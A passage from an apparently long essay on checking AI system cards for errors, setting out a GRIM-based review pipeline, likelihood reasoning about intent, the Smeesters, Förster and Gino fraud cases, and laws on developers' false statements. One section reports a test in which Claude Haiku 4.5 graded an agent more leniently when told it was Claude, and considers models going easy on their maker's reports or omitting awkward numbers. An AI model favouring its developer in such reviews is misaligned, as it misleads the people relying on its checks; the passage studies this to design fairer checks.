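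1. The user uploads the plan and the paper, and chooses what to compare, such as the sample size or the main outcomes.
2. The software cuts both documents into short overlapping passages and finds the ones most relevant to each topic.
3. A language model summarises those passages and decides whether the paper departs from the plan, follows it, or gives too little information to tell.
4. The report shows the original passages next to the model's answer, so that the user can make the final decision.

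A comparison takes up to ten minutes and costs about 40 cents. Cummins and colleagues say the tool often catches changes their own team had missed, including switched outcomes in clinical trials. In January 2026, however, they were still formally evaluating its accuracy, and they advised users to check everything by hand.

The same method would suit comparing a new system card with the previous one. The user would list the tests in the old card instead of outcomes, with the number of items, harness and effort level for each. The user can easily confirm a difference in any of these by reading the two passages side by side.

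Missing tests are harder to check because the software can't quote a passage that doesn't exist. It may also fail to find a test because the developer renamed it or put the result in a figure. Before anyone says that a developer dropped a test, it would be sensible to search the text for the test's name and then have a person look through the tables.

### A possible pipeline

The studies suggest giving language models the reading and fixed code the arithmetic. One way to do this with a system card would be:

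1. *Extract.* A language model lists every score with its model, test, number of items, number of runs and settings. For each entry it must copy the exact passage or table row that the information came from. A model from another company makes its own list.
2. *Compare the lists.* Code confirms that each copied passage really is in the card and marks the entries on which the two lists differ. A person settles those. Numbers read from plots need particular care, because there may be no text to match.
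3. *Calculate.* Code runs GRIM, recomputes the error margins, and checks totals and related scores. It records the assumptions behind every result, such as a single run or rounding to one decimal place.
4. *Read.* A language model looks for contradictions that need no arithmetic, like the Mythos Preview captions, and for changes from the previous card. It must quote both of the passages that conflict.
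5. *Review.* A person checks every flag against the card and discards the false alarms.
6. *Ask.* The developer gets the remaining flags and a reasonable time to reply before anyone publishes them.

The copied passages are the main protection against invented problems. If a model misreads 55.8% as 55.3%, for example, the code may correctly calculate that 55.3% is impossible, and the flag will look convincing. A reviewer who has the original row next to the flag can see the mistake in seconds.

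The final publication should include the number of scores checked and the number of flags that the reviewer rejected. It should also give the names and versions of the models, because the detection rate depends so much on them. The checkers could measure that rate by planting a few errors in a copy of the card before they begin. If the pipeline finds only three of ten planted errors, a clean result for the real card is weak evidence that the card has no errors.

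Most of what survives will be honest errors, since selective reporting rarely leaves a contradiction for the pipeline to find.

### When a developer's model checks its maker's report

Claude is an obvious choice for checking Anthropic's long system cards, but it might be too lenient with them. The Mythos Preview card describes a test for a related bias. Anthropic told several Claude models that an AI agent was either Claude or another company's model, and asked them to grade how safely it had behaved. The agent was actually the same small Claude model in both cases, and it wasn't one of the graders.

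Claude Haiku 4.5 gave more lenient grades when it believed the agent was Claude, especially after a reminder that it was Claude itself. For Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, the difference was less than 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. An earlier version of Mythos Preview showed a difference of less than 0.1 points, which wasn't statistically significant. Sonnet 4.6 was in between. (The text adds that Sonnet 4.6 showed less favouritism than "the 4.5 models", although Opus 4.5 showed hardly any. Anthropic probably meant the smaller 4.5 models, but this is another contradiction that a careful reader, human or not, could flag.)

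The results for the larger models are reassuring, but grading an agent's behaviour is a different task from looking for mistakes in a company's report. The Mythos Preview plots are also inconclusive. Opus 4.6 flagged errors in a card from its maker, Anthropic, but those errors made the company's new model look dishonest, so correcting them would help Anthropic. A more informative test would be whether Opus 4.6 also flags errors in Anthropic's favour.

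Researchers could test whether a model favors its own developer by planting the same errors, both flattering and unflattering, in two copies of a report, one with the developer's name on it and one with a rival's. Alharbi ran a similar test with universities and found that a prestigious affiliation changed neither the scores nor the number of errors found. If a model found 80% of the errors in the rival's copy and 70% in its developer's, detecting that difference 80% of the time would take about 290 errors per copy, by the simple formula for comparing two proportions. Using the same errors in both copies should reduce that number somewhat.

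A model from another company might be harsher on a competitor, and models also differ in how strict they are with everyone. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had a second AI judge, from a different company, regrade 30 of the agents' papers, and it passed twice as many as the original judge. But both judges ranked the groups of agents in the same order. It would be safer to use models from at least two companies and publish what each flagged.

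Running GRIM as fixed code limits the damage a biased model can do, because the same numbers give the same result whoever made the model that extracted them. A biased model could still omit an awkward number, so the code can also search the card's text for every percentage and show the reviewer any that no model extracted.

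## What a statistical anomaly proves

Suppose a checker finds that a score in a system card can't be right. The checker could then make three different claims, and each needs its own evidence:

| Claim | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|
| The number is wrong | a GRIM failure, once someone has confirmed the number of items and the rounding |
| The error favours the developer | the correct number |
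| The developer meant it | records of who changed the number and why, or many independent errors in the developer's favour |

A GRIM failure supports only the first claim. A score of 84.0% is impossible in a single run of 41 items, but the reported score could be too high, if the correct one is 82.9%, or too low, if it is 85.4%.

### What a GRIM failure says about intent

Likelihood ratios show how far a piece of evidence should move someone's opinion. Multiplying the odds before seeing the evidence by the ratio gives the new odds. If the odds of an explanation were 1 to 10 and the evidence is 20 times more probable under that explanation than under its rival, the new odds are 2 to 1.

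Suppose a checker tests 1,000 printed scores, each from a single run of 41 items and rounded to one decimal place. Of these, 989 are correct, ten contain typing errors and one is invented. With 41 items, a random wrong number fails GRIM 96% of the time. Some people who invent a score pick any percentage that looks good, which fails just as often. Others choose a number of correct answers and divide it by 41, which never fails. If half do each, an invented score fails 48% of the time. A correct score fails only when the checker has the wrong number of items, runs or decimals, which might happen 1% of the time.

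| Score | Number | Chance of failing GRIM | Expected failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 989 | 1% | 9.9 |
| Typing error | 10 | 96% | 9.6 |
| Invented | 1 | 48% | 0.5 |

Only about half of the 20 failures are real errors. If the developer confirms the number of items, how the scores were rounded, and that each score comes from a single run, the false alarms disappear, and a score that still fails is almost certainly wrong.

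A GRIM failure is much weaker evidence about intent. An invented score is half as likely to fail as a typing error (0.48/0.96), so the likelihood ratio is 0.5. Invented scores make up one in 11 of the wrong scores (9%), but only about 5% of the wrong scores that fail GRIM. A failure therefore makes an innocent explanation slightly more likely. Some inventors check that their numbers are possible, which makes invented scores less likely to fail than unchecked typing errors. The figures are hypothetical, but the ratio stays below 1 as long as typing errors fail about as often as random numbers do.

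*Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications of the GRIM Test in Forensic Metascience* recommends looking for other anomalies in the same paper, such as wrong p-values, implausible standard deviations and duplicated values. That helps if the anomalies have separate causes, but a single mistyped sample size can make a mean, a standard deviation and a p-value all look wrong.

### Errors in one direction

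Repeated errors can provide more evidence about intent if the checker knows the correct numbers. Suppose honest errors favour the developer half the time, while a developer that falsifies results makes 90% of its errors in its own favour. Each favourable error then multiplies the odds of falsification by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8, and each unfavourable one by 0.1/0.5, or 0.2.

However, honest errors may not be evenly split, because staff may recheck only the disappointing scores. The last column shows the result if 80% of the remaining honest errors are favourable.

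| Favourable errors | Ratio if honest errors split evenly | Ratio if 80% of honest errors are favourable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 5 of 5 | 19 | 1.8 |
| 8 of 10 | 4.4 | 0.6 |
| 10 of 10 | 357 | 3.2 |

If the odds were 20 to 1 against falsification before anyone looked at the direction of the errors, ten favourable errors out of ten would change them to about 18 to 1 in favour, assuming honest errors split evenly. If the developer rechecked unfavourable results more often than favourable ones, the odds would still be about 6 to 1 against. A reader who sees only the errors can't distinguish these cases, though in both the report makes the developer's results look better than they were.

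The errors also have to be independent. If one faulty spreadsheet formula raised ten scores, a checker should count it as one error, with a ratio of 1.8.

OpenAI's edits to the Astra launch page show how the calculation can favour a developer. Four of the eight changes on launch day were favourable and four were not. If honest changes are equally likely to be favourable or unfavourable, that pattern is about 60 times more probable under honesty than under this model of falsification. The real evidence is weaker, because some changes came in pairs on the same test, and a developer that cared only about its headline scores might leave a few unflattering changes elsewhere.

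### Refusing to share data

A refusal to share data, which people often treat as a sign of guilt, is strong evidence only if honest people rarely refuse. Brown and Heathers asked 21 groups of authors for data, and 12 (57%) provided nothing usable. If honest authors refuse that often and dishonest ones always do, the likelihood ratio is 1/0.57, or less than 2.

For AI developers, the ratio of the dishonest refusal rate to the honest one depends on what the checker asks for. Almost any responsible developer would refuse to publish questions about making weapons, so the ratio for that request is close to 1. The number of questions is rarely a secret. If 10% of honest developers and 60% of dishonest ones would refuse to give it, the ratio is 6. It would be fairer to ask for the number of questions first.

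### Two traps

A small p-value is not the probability that someone is innocent. In Simonsohn's simulations of the Smeesters quiz experiment, only 21 of 100,000 honest data sets, about 0.02%, had averages as similar as the published ones. The simulations assume honesty, so that percentage can't be the probability of innocence.

Suppose someone ran this test on a million papers, 1,000 of which contained data invented in this way, and half of the invented sets were that uniform. The test would flag 500 invented data sets and about 210 genuine ones. About 30% of the flagged papers would therefore contain genuine data, a share more than a thousand times the p-value.

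A small p-value can also mean that the model of honest data is wrong, as it was for some of the trials Carlisle flagged, which had mislabelled standard errors.

The second trap is to search through many numbers and report the strangest. If a card has 2,000 numbers and each has a one in 1,000 chance of looking odd, an honestly reported card will contain two odd numbers on average and has an 86% chance of containing at least one. Someone who publishes one of them with "p = 0.001" makes the same mistake as a developer who publishes the best of ten runs.

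If a checker runs 2,000 checks and one gives a p-value of 0.001, the Bonferroni correction multiplies that p-value by 2,000. The result is 2, so the oddity is no evidence. Checkers often don't know how many things they examined, though, because they forget the checks that found nothing. It is usually better to treat the first oddity as a hypothesis and test it on results that nobody has looked at yet.

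### The Dutch cases

Simonsohn first asked Dirk Smeesters for his raw data, then reported what he had found to Smeesters's head of school. According to The Psychologist, an inquiry at Erasmus University in Rotterdam then worked with two statistical experts and applied Simonsohn's method to 22 of the 29 papers that Smeesters had published or submitted since 2007. Only those 22 had the necessary data.

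The statistics were only part of the case against Smeesters. Retraction Watch's *Following investigation, Erasmus social psychology professor retracts two studies, resigns* (2012) reports that the university's committee found the results of two papers highly unlikely. Smeesters couldn't produce the raw data for them and told the committee that he had selected data to get a significant result. According to Erasmus Magazine's *RSM professor resigns after fraud*, he said he had lost the files in a hard drive crash and the paper originals in an office move, but the committee didn't believe him.

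Smeesters admitted selecting data but did not admit inventing any. In Erasmus Magazine's *Smeesters’ side of the story*, he says journals publish almost only significant results, which can lead people to massage their data. Simonsohn was convinced that some of the data were fabricated, based partly on the raw data of another study. The averages alone might not have shown this. In *The Smeesters affair*, the statistician Richard Gill argues that without the original data, the plans and a log of every step, people can only guess how results became too good to be true, and that fraud requires an intention to deceive.

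The university's first investigation may also have been too narrow. A follow-up committee examined 22 more articles in depth, and the university found misconduct in seven papers in total, according to Retraction Watch's *Final report in Smeesters case serves up seven retractions* (2014).

Two committees reached different conclusions from much the same statistics about the experiments of Jens Förster, a social psychologist at the University of Amsterdam. In many of these experiments, the middle group's average was almost exactly halfway between the averages of the other two groups. A university committee thought this practically impossible but did not find a breach of research integrity. In 2014 the Dutch national board for research integrity concluded that someone must have manipulated the data and that this was a breach. Förster denied manipulating anything.

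Chris Klaassen, a mathematician at the same university, tried to quantify such suspicions, and the university later used his method on other papers by Förster. In *Evidential Value in ANOVA-Regression Results in Scientific Integrity Studies* (2014), he compares how well a paper's printed results fit two hypotheses. One is that the underlying data are independent, as the standard analysis assumes. The other is that they depend on one another, which he takes as a sign of fabrication.

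This is a likelihood ratio, but it has two weaknesses. First, dropping inconvenient participants might also make results too regular, so dependence doesn't prove fabrication. Second, the fabrication hypothesis in Klaassen's earlier *Evidential Value in ANOVA Results in Favor of Fabrication* (2013) includes every positive amount of dependence, however small. If the investigator uses whichever amount fits best, the ratio can't fall below 1. Honest results can then never count in a researcher's favour, and multiplying the ratios from many papers can never reduce suspicion.

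### The Gino case

Data Colada is a blog by Simonsohn, Leif Nelson and Joe Simmons, who also invented the p-curve. In 2021 they told Harvard Business School that they had found evidence of fraud in four studies co-written by Francesca Gino, a professor there. Harvard investigated, put her on leave in 2023 and revoked her tenure in 2025. Gino denies any misconduct.

*Harvard's Gino Report Reveals How A Dataset Was Altered* (Simmons, 2024) describes one of the studies. Its 599 participants wrote about their hopes, their duties or the previous day, then rated how "dirty" or "inauthentic" a networking event made them feel. The researchers predicted high ratings after writing about duties and low ones after writing about hopes. In the data Gino posted online, suspiciously few people in the duties group gave all seven items the lowest rating, and suspiciously many answered with all 2s or all 3s.

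Harvard's investigators compared the posted data with the file in Gino's account on the survey platform. The seven ratings differed for 104 participants:

- In the duties group, the posted ratings were higher for 88 people.
- In the hopes group, they were lower for 16 people.

All 104 differences favoured the prediction, and the predicted effect existed only in the posted file.

Gino suggested that a research assistant might have made honest mistakes, or that someone had broken into her account and altered the platform's copy. Simmons answers the second suggestion by comparing the ratings with what participants wrote about the event. One person wrote that it made them feel "dirty". This person's ratings were all 7, the highest, in the platform's file and all 1 in the posted file. Across the altered rows, participants' words matched the ratings in the platform's file and contradicted those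 in the posted file. Gino had sued Simmons by then, so he is not neutral, but Data Colada has published the data and code for his comparison.

The comparison is strong evidence that the posted numbers were wrong and that the errors helped the hypothesis, but it doesn't identify who made the changes. Harvard needed computer records and emails for that, and the two sides dispute how to interpret them. *Metadata Falsificada* (Simonsohn, 2026) describes the records for another of the four studies. A research assistant emailed Gino data on 98 people on a Friday afternoon. By Sunday afternoon, Gino had sent her co-authors results based on 101 people, with many values changed. Simonsohn argues that nobody else had time to make the changes. Gino has called the allegations of fabrication false in a sworn statement. She says Harvard's own forensic expert disagreed with the timeline of computer files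 behind the university's finding on the study of hopes and duties, according to *Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino Asks Court to Reconsider Ruling* (Chavez and Devine Guzmán, 2026).

In 2023 Gino sued Harvard, her dean and the three bloggers for $25 million. *Our (First?) Day In Court* (Nelson, Simmons and Simonsohn, 2024) explains the bloggers' defence against the defamation claims. They had published the data and their analysis, and American law protects opinions drawn from published facts, including their opinion that someone had altered the data. The judge dismissed the defamation claims in 2024. *Judge Sides With Harvard in Gino's Tenure Case* (Flaherty, 2026) reports that Gino, as a public figure, had to show malice and hadn't done so. *Harvard Professor's Defamation Claim Tossed by Federal Judge* (Bloomberg Law, 2024) quotes the ruling on Harvard's retraction notices, which "do not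 directly accuse Professor Gino of data fraud" and explain at length what Harvard had relied on.

Defendants who win a defamation case can still face high legal costs. The judge thought Gino's defamation claims against the bloggers were weak but refused to make her pay their legal costs, according to Poets&Quants' *Francesca Gino Wins A Round In Her Continuing Courtroom Drama* (2025).

In November 2026 the judge also ruled for Harvard on Gino's eight remaining claims. He decided that no reasonable jury could find that Harvard had acted dishonestly or without a reasonable basis, which is a much easier question than whether Gino had committed misconduct. Chavez (2026), in *Federal Judge Dismisses Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino’s Claims, Averting Trial*, notes that the judge did not decide whether she had. Gino has asked him to reconsider one claim. Harvard's claim that she gave it a falsified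 data set in her defence is still pending, and she denies that too.

### What the law says about AI developers

Readers of a system card can't demand an AI company's files the way a university can demand a professor's. Regulators and courts sometimes can, and several laws now cover false statements by developers.

*California SB 53* (2025) bans "materially false or misleading" statements by frontier developers about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, also must not mislead people about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. The ban exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which rewrites the state's RAISE Act, has the same ban and exemption.

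| Law | Statements covered | State of mind required | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | catastrophic risk and safety frameworks | none, but good faith and reasonableness together are a defence | state attorney general, up to $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | the same | the same | state attorney general, up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
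| EU AI Act, Article 101 | information that the European Commission requests about general-purpose models | intent or negligence | the Commission, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| US securities law, Rule 10b-5 | statements important to investors, in connection with buying or selling securities | intent, or recklessness in most courts | the securities regulator and investors |
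| US securities law, Section 11 | a company's registration statement for selling securities | none for the company itself | investors |

The two state laws probably don't cover an inflated programming score unless it bears on a catastrophic risk. Both define that as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A wrong score on a biology or hacking test could be covered if the error was material, meaning important enough to matter, but a rounding error of 0.1 points almost never would be.

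Neither state requires proof that the developer meant to mislead anyone. An honest mistake is exempt only if it was also reasonable, so a developer that skipped basic checks on a danger test could break the law in good faith. This makes evidence that a number is wrong more useful than it would be in a fraud case. New York's original text banned only statements the developer *knew* were false or misleading, but it also covered omissions, according to the National Law Review. California's legislators weakened their bill too, adding the exemption and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly.

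The lack of a ban on omissions matters when a developer runs ten danger tests and publishes only the five reassuring results. The developer has made no false statement about those five, so the attorney general would have to argue that publishing them without the others was misleading. Securities law makes a similar distinction. In 2024 the US Supreme Court ruled in *Macquarie v. Moab* that silence alone doesn't violate Rule 10b-5's provision on misleading statements, though a half-truth can. Reporting that a model scored 61% may be a half-truth if that was the best of ten attempts and investors would assume it was the only one.

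Investors who sue under Rule 10b-5 also face a test that resembles a likelihood ratio. Under another Supreme Court ruling, *Tellabs v. Makor* (2007), the facts in their complaint must make intent or recklessness at least as compelling an explanation as any innocent one. A single GRIM failure would not meet that standard, because a typing error explains it better. An error in a registration statement is riskier for a company, because investors who sue under Section 11 need to show only that the statement contained a material error or misleading omission.

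The EU provision covers what a developer tells the Commission when asked, so a false number in a public system card doesn't automatically fall under it. But the Commission could ask for the item-level results behind that number, and a developer that carelessly sent incomplete or misleading results could be fined.

### A fair procedure

Most anomalies will never reach a regulator, so the people who find them have to treat developers fairly without a court to supervise them. A reasonable procedure would be:

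1. *Save the evidence.* Archive the report before contacting anyone, because the developer may correct it without saying so.
2. *Ask privately.* Send the developer the calculation, the assumptions behind it and a specific question, such as how many items the test had. Data Colada's *Policy on Soliciting Feedback From Authors* (2019) is to share drafts seven days before publication. A week is long enough to confirm a number of items, but searching old run logs may take longer.
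3. *Publish the reply.* Data Colada links to authors' responses, even when they arrive after the post. The developer should be free to have its own expert examine the check. Gino's lawyers complained that Harvard's limit of two advisers had kept her from hiring one, as Ethier (2026), in *Francesca Gino Tells Court Harvard ‘Tries To Completely Sidestep’ The Central Question*, reports.
4. *Publish the whole check.* Include the data, the code and the checks that found nothing, and put a date on any correction. If the checker agreed to delay publication, the post should mention that. Gino alleged that her dean had made a secret deal with Data Colada, and although the judge found only hearsay to support it, an open agreement would have avoided the argument.
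5. *Match the wording to the evidence.* Each step up in the table below needs the evidence next to it.

| Evidence | Wording it supports |
|---|---|
| The score fails GRIM with an assumed number of items | "This score is impossible if the test had 41 items and one run." |
| The developer confirms the items, runs and rounding | "This score is wrong." |
| The correct score is known | "The error raised the model's score by 2.4 points." |
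| Many independent errors, nearly all favourable | "These errors favour the developer more often than chance would explain." |
| Internal records show that someone knowingly entered a false score | "Someone at the company falsified this score." |

An outsider who has only system cards and the developer's replies can get as far as the fourth row. Reaching the last row usually takes a whistleblower, a regulator or a lawsuit.
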